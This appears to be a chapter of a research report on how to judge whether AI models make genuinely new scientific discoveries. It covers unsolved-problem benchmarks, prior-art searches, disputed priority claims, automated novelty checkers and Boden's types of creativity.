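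That would be a serious problem for an Einstein test, since a model can hardly work out a new theory without reasoning. A model that has read about general relativity could also be guided by it without mentioning anything later than 1913. For experiments on past science, researchers must currently choose between weak models that mostly lack the later knowledge and strong models that have it.

### Unsolved problems

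Problems that nobody has solved can make a fair test for a strong model. FrontierMath Erdős consists of conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked 68 of the 652 still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Epoch AI states each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture, so the grader doesn't need to know the answer.

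In the first run, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five, including the one that had cost $405. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. By 29 October, 17 of the conjectures had been solved, whether by these models or by anyone else, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

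Models trained after a conjecture was solved may have read the solution. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on text up to the end of October, 51 conjectures would remain.

A failure on this test is weak evidence that a model can't do the mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep result that nobody had put into Lean.

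Solving an open problem shows that the model did not simply repeat a known solution, unless an overlooked paper had already solved it. But the solution may not contain a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. They say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known methods. Bloom chose the 68 problems to make such solutions less likely. He thinks their solutions will probably contain important new ideas, though some may be surprisingly simple.

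Even telling whether two proofs share an idea takes judgement. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. This makes the result hard to dismiss as a lucky guess, but mathematicians will need longer to decide how original the arguments are.

Fixing the list of problems in advance also reveals the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on announcements of AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". A selection can show that a model can solve hard problems, but not how often it does.

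Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their AI agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems stated in Lean, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The Erdős count depends on what one calls a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously settled only four of the seven.

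### Rediscovery, held-out prediction and discovery

Rediscovery is usually the weakest of the three as evidence that a model can find new things, because the answer already exists and the experimenters know it. They can choose data and variables that make the answer easy to find, even without meaning to. BACON, an early discovery program, found forms of well-known scientific laws by searching numerical data for constant ratios, products and differences. King values BACON mainly for showing that a machine could carry out part of the discovery process as explicit steps.

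In held-out prediction, the model must produce an answer that was not available when its training ended but that the evaluator has by the time of marking. This removes the most obvious source of recall and still lets the evaluator choose questions known to have answers. First Proof does something similar with mathematics problems that its contributors have solved but never published. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten such problems, and seven of them received at least one passing grade. The method relies on the contributors keeping their solutions private and not giving hints.

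Prospective discovery is the strongest evidence, because nobody has the answer when the model starts work, so it can't leak. King's robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, and carried them out with laboratory robots. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. A much more famous example is the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved it on 20 November 2026. No training set contained that proof. Fixed rules about human help would have made it easier to tell how much of it came from the models and how much from Alpöge.

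This ranking compares tests only by how well they rule out a known answer, but the difficulty of the problem can matter more. If a model with no trace of later physics in its training data arrived at general relativity, that would be much better evidence of scientific ability than a proof of an easy lemma that nobody had tried to prove.

### How little a small test can show

New problems are expensive to write and go stale once solutions appear, so tests made of them are often small. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 fresh problems. A standard 95% interval for its true success rate, called the Wilson interval, is

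(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate (0.5), n is the number of problems (20) and z is 1.96. The result is about 30% to 70%. A model that solves a third of such problems and one that solves two thirds are both compatible with the score. With 50 successes in 100, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%, and halving it again would take roughly 400 problems.

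GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, which gives an interval of about 1% to 10%. The interval for the models that settled none is 0% to about 5%. Because the intervals overlap, the scores alone barely separate the models. If two equally good models differed on exactly two conjectures, one or the other would settle both half the time. The repeated attempts are more convincing, since GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models had only one attempt at each.

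These intervals also treat the conjectures as independent, which they may not be. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom would be surprised if a single insight settled all seven, but if one did, the score would rise by ten percentage points.

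## Checking whether someone found it first

A test on unsolved problems relies on nobody having solved them already. Checking this requires a search for prior art, meaning earlier work, published or not, that contains the result. The term comes from patent law, where a single earlier description of an invention can defeat an application. If a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on who searched, where they looked and what they would have counted as a match.

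### What counts as a match

Searchers can compare wording, claims or methods. A search for wording would find the 1974 lemma only if someone had scanned the volume and the lemma was written in the same terms the model used. Comparing claims means checking whether an earlier result is equivalent to the new one or implies it. This usually takes a specialist, because a more general theorem can include the lemma as an unstated special case. Methods need a separate comparison, because a model might prove an old theorem in a new way or use routine techniques to prove a conjecture for the first time.

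Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give examples of precedents that are hard to find. In 1947 the mathematician Marshall Hall published an example that disproves a conjecture Erdős posed decades later. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers another Erdős problem, apparently without its authors realising. A third problem is a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search for Erdős's name would probably have missed all three.

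A failed search is strong evidence of novelty only if the search would probably have found any precedent that existed. A search would almost certainly find an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because whoever proved it would have become famous. But an old solution to a problem that only a dozen people have ever thought about could easily go unnoticed. Some AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems have no known precedent, yet Feng and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that people had already found even these and thought them too minor to publish, in which case no literature search would find them.

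Who searches also matters. The model itself or the team running it usually searches first, and a team with a discovery to announce has less reason to keep looking than a rival does. Specialists in the field know of results that are hard to find by keyword, but many of them look only after the announcement.

### Ten open problems with published solutions

Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems labels each one open or solved. According to Feng and colleagues, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

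In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. The model had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom had not known about, but posts by OpenAI staff gave many readers the impression that it had solved the problems itself.

The solutions were missing from the website but had already been published. GPT-5 was still useful, because it found papers that mathematicians had looked for and missed. But it had shown an ability to search the literature, and an evaluator who took the announcement as evidence of mathematical discovery would have credited it with a different ability.

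### The Gemini study of 700 conjectures

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the catalogue then listed as open. They had built it on Google's Gemini Deep Think model and included a component to check draft solutions written in ordinary mathematical language. 212 answers passed this check. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant area, narrowed these to 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. The table gives the final counts.

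| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers, full or partial | 5 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 50 were valid but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, but more often Aletheia had misread a technical term with several accepted meanings. In one case it correctly solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had printed it, and outside experts then pointed out that his wording was wrong.

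Of the 13 remaining answers, all correct and addressing the intended questions, eight were to problems that already had published solutions. For five of these, Aletheia located the published solution. For the other three, it produced a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one in print. The remaining five answers appear to be new. Two are full solutions, and three each solve one part of a problem with several parts.

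The new answers were also modest. One of the two full solutions follows immediately from published results, and the study's experts thought that none of the five answers would make a research paper by itself. They rated the other full solution as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest, and it later grew into a paper written with human mathematicians. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. This conclusion applies to the problems that Aletheia solved and is weak evidence about the 687 others or the harder conjectures that models have settled since.

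Feng and colleagues' count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts, for reasons to do with the literature rather than mistakes in the mathematics. They found that this final check took longer than any other step, and they call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They had reason to be careful, since people had already announced AI-assisted solutions to three other Erdős problems as new and then found them in the literature.

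### Repeating a source without knowing it

It is unclear whether Aletheia worked out the three rediscovered solutions or remembered them. Feng and colleagues read the logs of its reasoning and found no sign that it had taken the solutions directly from the published ones. But the logs record only what Aletheia looked up and wrote down during the task, not what its model learned in training, and the training data could have included the published solutions or textbook passages based on them.

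A model may reproduce something it learned in training without crediting the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism." A formal proof in Lean doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show where the argument came from. The developer could search the training data for the published solution, but the search could miss a paraphrase.

Once someone has found the published solution, uncertainty about whether the model recalled it affects only how much ability the result demonstrates and who deserves credit. If nobody has found it, a recalled solution will also be mistaken for a new one. This risk is greatest for obscure results, because literature searches are most likely to miss them.

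### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), the work began with one prompt asking Claude to search DNA sequences for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude then worked as agents for 21 hours. They started with more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected 3,500 systems for a closer look and wrote reports on 20 of them.

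One report described a family of viral systems that Anthropic named ART. Each has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, which was first noticed as a strange pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and is now the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, so the claim to novelty depends on the repeats and the partner gene. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no one has shown that it can edit genes.

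张 reports that the agent checked for prior art by comparing the find with known families and searching the literature before passing it to people, but a literature search cannot find an unpublished thesis.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern. The researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Mestre had used Claude heavily in his work, and his private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the systems. He told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

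*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre at first wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, and that he has stopped using Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

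Anthropic's reply appeared in a New York Times article, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two most direct ways the discovery could have come from Mestre's account. His claim to have been first could still be true, because two groups can find the same thing independently.

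### What records could settle it

Mestre's claim to priority depends on his own files. Outside biologists would need drafts with dates that someone else can confirm, such as a chapter sent to a supervisor or a copy in a university server's backups. They could then check whether the drafts describe the same enzymes, repeats and partner gene. Since the work is unpublished, outsiders have not been able to make this comparison.

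Anthropic holds the evidence about training and access. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's text and sequences, and check the logs of who opened his conversations. The auditor would only need to publish a yes or no, so neither side would have to reveal confidential material. A yes would show that the material was available to the model or the team, but not that it led to the discovery. If the search also covered paraphrases and close variants of the sequences, a no would be convincing.

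How much people directed the search is a separate question. Recul reports Anthropic's position that people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. It also quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The records useful for judging people's role are the full prompt, any earlier failed runs, all the agents' transcripts and an account of how people chose which reports to pursue.

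*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the find by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, uses some of these records. It reports that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the raw DNA, and it connects this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the agent saw the pattern in the data rather than just recalling a description of it. It is weaker evidence about why the agent looked there, since something learned in training can affect where a model looks without appearing in a transcript. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his analyses. If that model also found the repeats, his files were not necessary for the discovery.

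### Automated novelty checkers

Some AI systems generate thousands of research ideas, too many for specialists to check by hand. So most of these systems include an automated novelty checker, which compares each idea with earlier papers and rejects those it classifies as old. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checkers and one of their own, ClaimNov.

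Researchers started with 95 recent machine-learning papers and had a language model rewrite each as four disguised research proposals, 380 in all. The disguises ranged from changing only the voice to starting from a different theory and making the numbers vaguer. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a proposal could come from the original paper. A checker then saw the proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers, including the original, and the correct response was to reject the proposal.

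A checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score on this test, so Liu and colleagues added two controls. In one, they removed the original paper from the pool, which made the proposal new relative to the remaining papers. In the other, they used 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier papers but that researchers later published, at least in part. A good checker should rarely reject anything in either control. The table gives the percentage of proposals each checker rejected.

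| Checker | Original in pool | Original removed | Ideas published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 100 | 24 | 52 |
| Si and colleagues' checker | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| CoI-Agent | 97 | 8 | 4 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 95 | 31 | 39 |
| ResearchAgent | 89 | 68 | 99 |
| ARC | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ClaimNov | 97 | 5 | 2 |

Of the seven existing checkers, only CoI-Agent both caught nearly all the disguised papers and accepted nearly all the new ideas. Most of the others rejected far too many ideas, and two rejected few or none. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI-Scientist-v2 do not give a plain yes or no, so Liu and colleagues had to add pass marks or final questions, and the results for these three depend partly on those additions.

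ClaimNov works by splitting a proposal into its separate claims, two or three on average. It looks for similar claims in the earlier papers and has a language model rate how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest as e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The new claim's novelty score is then

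1 − (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

Suppose ClaimNov retrieves ten earlier claims. One covers the new claim completely and the other nine are unrelated. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is just under 2, so the novelty score is about 0.5. A patent examiner would give it zero, because one complete precedent is enough to show that a claim isn't new. ClaimNov partly avoids this problem by having a stronger model read the matching claims and make the final decision. With that step, it caught 367 of the 380 disguised papers, compared with 349 using the scores alone.

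Checkers are much less reliable at identifying which part of a proposal is old. Liu and colleagues collected 160 cases in which a human reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of a submission's claims. With that paper in the pool, ClaimNov ranked it first in only 21% of cases. Si and colleagues' checker identified it in 47%, but it also rejected about four in five of the proposals.

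The detection rates in the table also leave out the hardest step, finding the original paper among millions. ClaimNov rejected a disguised proposal and named its source 96% of the time when the source was one of 20 papers. If a real search found the source only half the time, that figure would fall to about 48%. The test covers only machine-learning research, and the same model wrote the disguises and made the final judgements, which could have made the disguises easier to spot.

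### How the prompt changes the verdict

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues asked six language models which of two research ideas was more novel. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. In the main test, the other came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, which had received only the name of a research area and an instruction to think of something new. The researchers assumed that the human idea was more novel. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which and chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the best of the six models had got wrong.

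One version of the prompt said that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another version left out the sentence about reviewers. Leaving it out lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as wrong, so part of the drop may be indecision. But the model was given the same ideas both times, so it was unreliable whether or not the researchers were right about which ideas were more novel.

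The effect was hard to predict from one setting to another. When both ideas in a pair came from human papers, the same omission lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. Testing only on human papers would have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, even though it failed on AI-generated ideas.

Giving the models related papers to read helped less than one might expect. One model had agreed with the human reviewers that an idea was novel, but after seeing two papers that each contained half of the idea, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination. Sternlicht and colleagues also let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run unlimited searches for papers from before the conference deadline. Judging ideas one at a time, it scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts scored 0.89 at a tenth of the cost.

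These results don't contradict the high scores of CoI-Agent and ClaimNov, because the tasks differ. Whether one of 20 papers contains a proposal is a fairly definite question, but there is no agreed standard for judging how novel an idea is, so the wording of the prompt has more influence on the answer. An automated checker is therefore most useful when it names a specific earlier paper, which a specialist can read and compare with the new claim. When it names none, the specialist has little to check, and in a case like Mestre's the earlier work may not be anywhere a checker can search.

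## Kinds of creativity as a scale of novelty

A literature search may show that a result is new without showing whether it is a small variation on earlier work or a break with it. Many AI researchers describe that difference using categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Some number the categories, so that a piece of work can score anywhere from "routine" to "transformational". The categories help explain what kind of novelty someone is claiming, but the scores don't reliably rank results by importance, difficulty or danger.

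### Boden's distinctions

Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is P-creative even though Shakespeare had it first. The reference set is one mind's earlier ideas for P-creativity and the human record for H-creativity. A model that proved the 1974 lemma without having seen it would be P-creative at most.

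Boden also sorts ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, which makes new ideas possible.

The three kinds of creativity surprise people for different reasons. A new combination is surprising because it was unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. An exploratory idea is surprising because nobody had noticed that it fits a familiar style. A transformational idea seems impossible until someone has it. Boden (1994), in *Précis of The creative mind*, therefore separates "improbabilist" from "impossibilist" creativity. This resembles the difference between low and zero probability under a training distribution, except that the limits are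 set by a style of thinking rather than a dataset.

### A conceptual space made of musical keys

Boden calls a style of thinking a conceptual space, made up of the rules that determine which ideas a person working in that style can produce. One of her examples in *Creativity* (1994) is Western music with a home key, where a piece may leave that key for a while but has to return to it.

A simplified version of this space is small enough to count. Suppose every piece has four sections, each in one of the twelve major keys, and the last section must be in the same key as the first. There are 12 choices for the first section and 12 for each middle section, so the space contains 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible plans. A composer who has only heard pieces that go from C to G and back might try C, F sharp, A, C. The rules always allowed that plan, so finding it is exploration. Real composers explored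 this way for centuries, making increasingly daring changes of key.

Dropping the rule about returning home raises the number of plans to 12⁴ = 20,736, of which 19,008 were impossible before. Changing the rule is transformation. Schoenberg's step was larger, because he gave up the home key altogether and moved into atonal music.

Combination doesn't require changing these rules. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of a composer who puts a cuckoo's call into a symphony. The composer joins two familiar things, and the symphony can still end in the home key.

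### Turning the types into scores

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's types into instructions for a search program. The program combines by changing the source from which it builds a solution, explores by changing the solution but keeping the rules, and transforms by changing the rules about which solutions are allowed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the types as levels and suggests that the highest may be the hallmark of superintelligence.

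Boden describes transformation as the deepest form of creativity, but she doesn't dismiss the others. She points out that the vast majority of original work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. If the types were ranked by novelty, most great work would fall in the middle.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a scoring system for AI agents that write machine-learning programs. The agents worked on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Each agent had eight hours and at most ten completed attempts per run. Graders then compared each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run.

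| Score | Label | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine | Repeating an earlier attempt or slightly adjusting a setting |
| 1 | Combinational | A new mix of parts that all appeared in earlier attempts |
| 2 | Exploratory | A new part or setting within the same general approach |
| 3 | Hybrid | A new mix and a new part in the same step |
| 4 | Transformational | A new way of representing the problem, or a new objective, type of data or kind of tool |

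Three people independently graded 300 attempts. Their agreement was 0.724 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5's grades, based on the same rubric, had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the final human grades, compared with 0.637 for the best measure based on embeddings.

People can apply the rubric fairly consistently, and a model can rank attempts in roughly the same order as people do. But a high rank correlation doesn't mean the grades match, since a grader who gave every attempt one point too many could still have a perfect correlation. Some models do give higher grades than others. GPT-5 scored attempts by Qwen3-32B, an open model, 0.30 points higher on average than DeepSeek V3.2 did. The gap was 0.13 on GPT-5's own attempts.

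Consistent grading also doesn't show that "transformational" means here what it meant to Boden. Switching from a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to a transformer scores a 4 because the agent hadn't tried it yet in that run, even though textbooks cover both designs. The model grader must also give a first attempt a 4 by convention, since there is nothing to compare it with. Bhushan and colleagues treat first attempts only as a baseline when they plot the scores.

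Novelty scores generally fell during a run, as both agents and human competitors settled on an approach and refined it. The fall did not seem to hurt performance, since changes in novelty from one attempt to the next had almost no correlation with changes in performance (between −0.11 and 0.06).

### Novelty compared with human solutions

Bhushan and colleagues scored novelty relative to people on a different scale, from 0 to 4, which doesn't follow Boden's types. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions. A program retrieved the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and GPT-5 checked six aspects of the method, such as the core algorithm and data representation. An aspect counted as new only if the agent's approach differed from every retrieved human solution. The researchers scored medal-winning human solutions the same way, against earlier human work.

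| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Written for a different competition | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 agent | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B agents (two versions) | 0.84 and 0.80 |
| Gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Bronze medallists | 0.29 |

The GPT-5 agent's solutions scored almost twice as high for novelty as those of gold medallists, but only 21% of its runs were good enough for any medal. In one run, on identifying cassava leaf diseases, the agent reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt. It then kept refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

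The top row is a check on the scale. The researchers took programs that agents had written for one competition and scored them as if they were answers to another. They argue that the GPT-5 agent's novelty wasn't aimless, because it scored well below these mismatched programs. That is reasonable, but it also means an agent could outscore every group of medallists by solving the wrong problem. N-gram novelty has the same weakness, since it gives high marks to gibberish. Bhushan and colleagues know this and measure usefulness separately. Their human graders checked only the scale based on Boden's types, so there is less evidence that GPT-5 applies this scale as a person would.

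### Testing one type at a time

Researchers can design tasks that call for a particular type of creativity instead of scoring finished work. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents KOMBINE, a test in which a model must find a connection between two unrelated things. The current version covers 75 people and 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

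In the association task, the model has to find a chain of links between two things. Claude Opus 5, for instance, linked a radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*. In the analogy task, the model has to find matching structures in the two things and use them to invent something. Claude Fable 5 compared barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites on a mattress cover, and proposed a "whale groomer drone" to do the work of a vacuum cleaner. In the blending task, the model has to merge the two things into one concept with properties of its own.

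Models did 10 to 16 percentage points better at associations and analogies than at blends. People scored below nearly every model on all three tasks. Boden wrote in 2009 that combination was the hardest type for AI because programs lacked people's huge store of everyday knowledge. Language models have that knowledge, and on this test at least, the order has reversed. As far as the comparison shows, the people were not professional inventors or poets. Spelling out explicit chains of relations also probably suits models.

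KOMBINE also found similarities between models' answers that scoring one answer at a time would miss. About one in five concepts the models invented shared two or more properties with another model's invention for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies. A combination that is unfamiliar to people can therefore still resemble what several other models would produce.

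*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark built around all three types. Its problems come from 40 templates, which lets the researchers control what a model is trained on. For exploration, the model is trained on easy versions of a problem and tested on harder ones. For combination, it is trained on two skills separately and tested on problems that require both. For transformation, the test problems look like the training problems, but the method that worked in training fails or takes far too long.

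One transformative problem asks how many words of length n you can make from n − 1 copies each of three letters. From the practice problems, the model learns to go through the cases one by one, which becomes impractical as n grows. The shortcut is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the ones that use too many copies of a letter. Only three words do that, each a single letter repeated n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. For five-letter words it is 243 − 3 = 240.

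Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on about 1,000 practice problems for each type. In one kind of logic puzzle, practice on easy versions raised accuracy on harder ones by 53 percentage points. Gains on problems that combined two practised skills were mostly small. On the transformative problems, accuracy after training was often 0%, and on one about matrices it fell from 70% to 40%. The only notable gain on these problems was 10 points, and it came from easy variants that the old method could still solve.

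This is good evidence that practising one method didn't teach this model to find another. But counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick, and the model's pre-training data may well have included it. In OMEGA, a problem is "transformative" if it differs from the practice problems, so it need not be new to the model, let alone to history. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a base model with 7 billion weights solved 42 of a sample of 100 transformative problems without further training. No version of the model could solve another 34, which left only about 24 that could show whether training had helped.

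Newer models do better overall, but the published scores give little information about the three types separately. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports only overall OMEGA scores, with 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights, and between 47.7% and 50.8% for two Qwen 3 models of the same size. No OMEGA scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, which have settled research problems far harder than anything in the benchmark.

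### Three proofs from 2026

Real discoveries are harder to classify than templated problems because nobody has specified in advance what counts as the familiar method. Three proofs that AI models produced in 2026 show how much the classification depends on the classifier.

An AI model settled a 60-year-old problem posed by Erdős. Terence Tao said that people working on it had favoured a suboptimal first step, and the model started with a different one. This looks like exploration, since the better first step was available to everyone. Boden compares exploration to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along. But she also says that people transform a conceptual space when they drop one of its constraints. If the usual first step had become part of how specialists thought about the problem, the model dropped a constraint, and its solution would count as transformation.

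The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is the best candidate for combination, because it applied the tools of one field to a famous problem in another. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this with algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers.

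One could also call it exploration, because number theory was already part of the problem. Erdős's examples used square grids of whole-number points. In such a grid, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid fivefold puts those 12 points one unit away. Finding good grids therefore means finding numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways, which is an old question in number theory. On this description, the model took Erdős's approach much further.

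The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is the strongest candidate for transformation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm is likely to do it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

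That is strong testimony that the proof contains something new. But a new construction can still belong to an established kind of argument. To call the proof transformational in Boden's sense, a specialist would have to name a rule that earlier attempts obeyed and this one broke. The proof also exists in Lean, where every step follows the same fixed rules of inference, so when described as a Lean program it counts as exploration, as does every other proof that Lean accepts.

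### Why the types do not form a scale

The computer scientist Alan Bundy made a similar point about games in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). A rugby team that finds a new tactic within the rules is exploring. The board that changes the rules is transforming the game, but at a higher level it is also exploring a larger space of possible rule books, guided by aims such as safety and entertainment.

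Boden replies that the distinction holds because transformation changes some of the rules the search started with, while exploration changes none. This works if everyone agrees on the starting rules. A computer program has them written down, but a branch of mathematics usually doesn't. She concedes that the line isn't sharp, since even a trivial rule change allows things that were impossible before. She recommends counting superficial changes as exploration, so someone has to judge how deep a change goes.

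Sometimes there is a principled way to judge how deep a change is, by how many later choices depend on the rule being changed. Boden describes a set of rules for designing houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses. The fireplace comes early, and many later choices depend on it, while balconies come near the end and affect little else. A change to the fireplace rule is therefore deeper than a change to the balcony rule. Mathematicians could similarly ask how many later results depend on the assumption that a proof abandons, though finding out might take years.

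Even if everyone agreed on the labels, the numbers would be hard to interpret. Bhushan and colleagues put combination below exploration. OMEGA presents them in the opposite order, and combination was harder for the small model. Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the easiest type for people and the hardest for machines. An average score also treats the steps between types as equal, so an agent with one routine attempt and one transformational attempt would get the same average as an agent with two exploratory ones.

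*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any single scale would work. Gangloff divides mathematical creativity into several mechanisms, including bridging distant fields, borrowing analogies from the sciences and reflecting on mathematical practice itself. He thinks skill in one probably doesn't carry over to the others. If so, a model could be very good at bridging fields and very bad at reflecting on mathematical practice, and a single score wouldn't show the difference.

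A higher type of creativity isn't necessarily more valuable. A graphics program by Karl Sims randomly alters its own rules and can produce images that look nothing like their predecessors. Boden calls it "almost too transformational" because it can't keep to a style long enough to develop it. The unit-distance disproof settled a famous problem, and it would matter just as much if everyone agreed that it only combined existing ideas.

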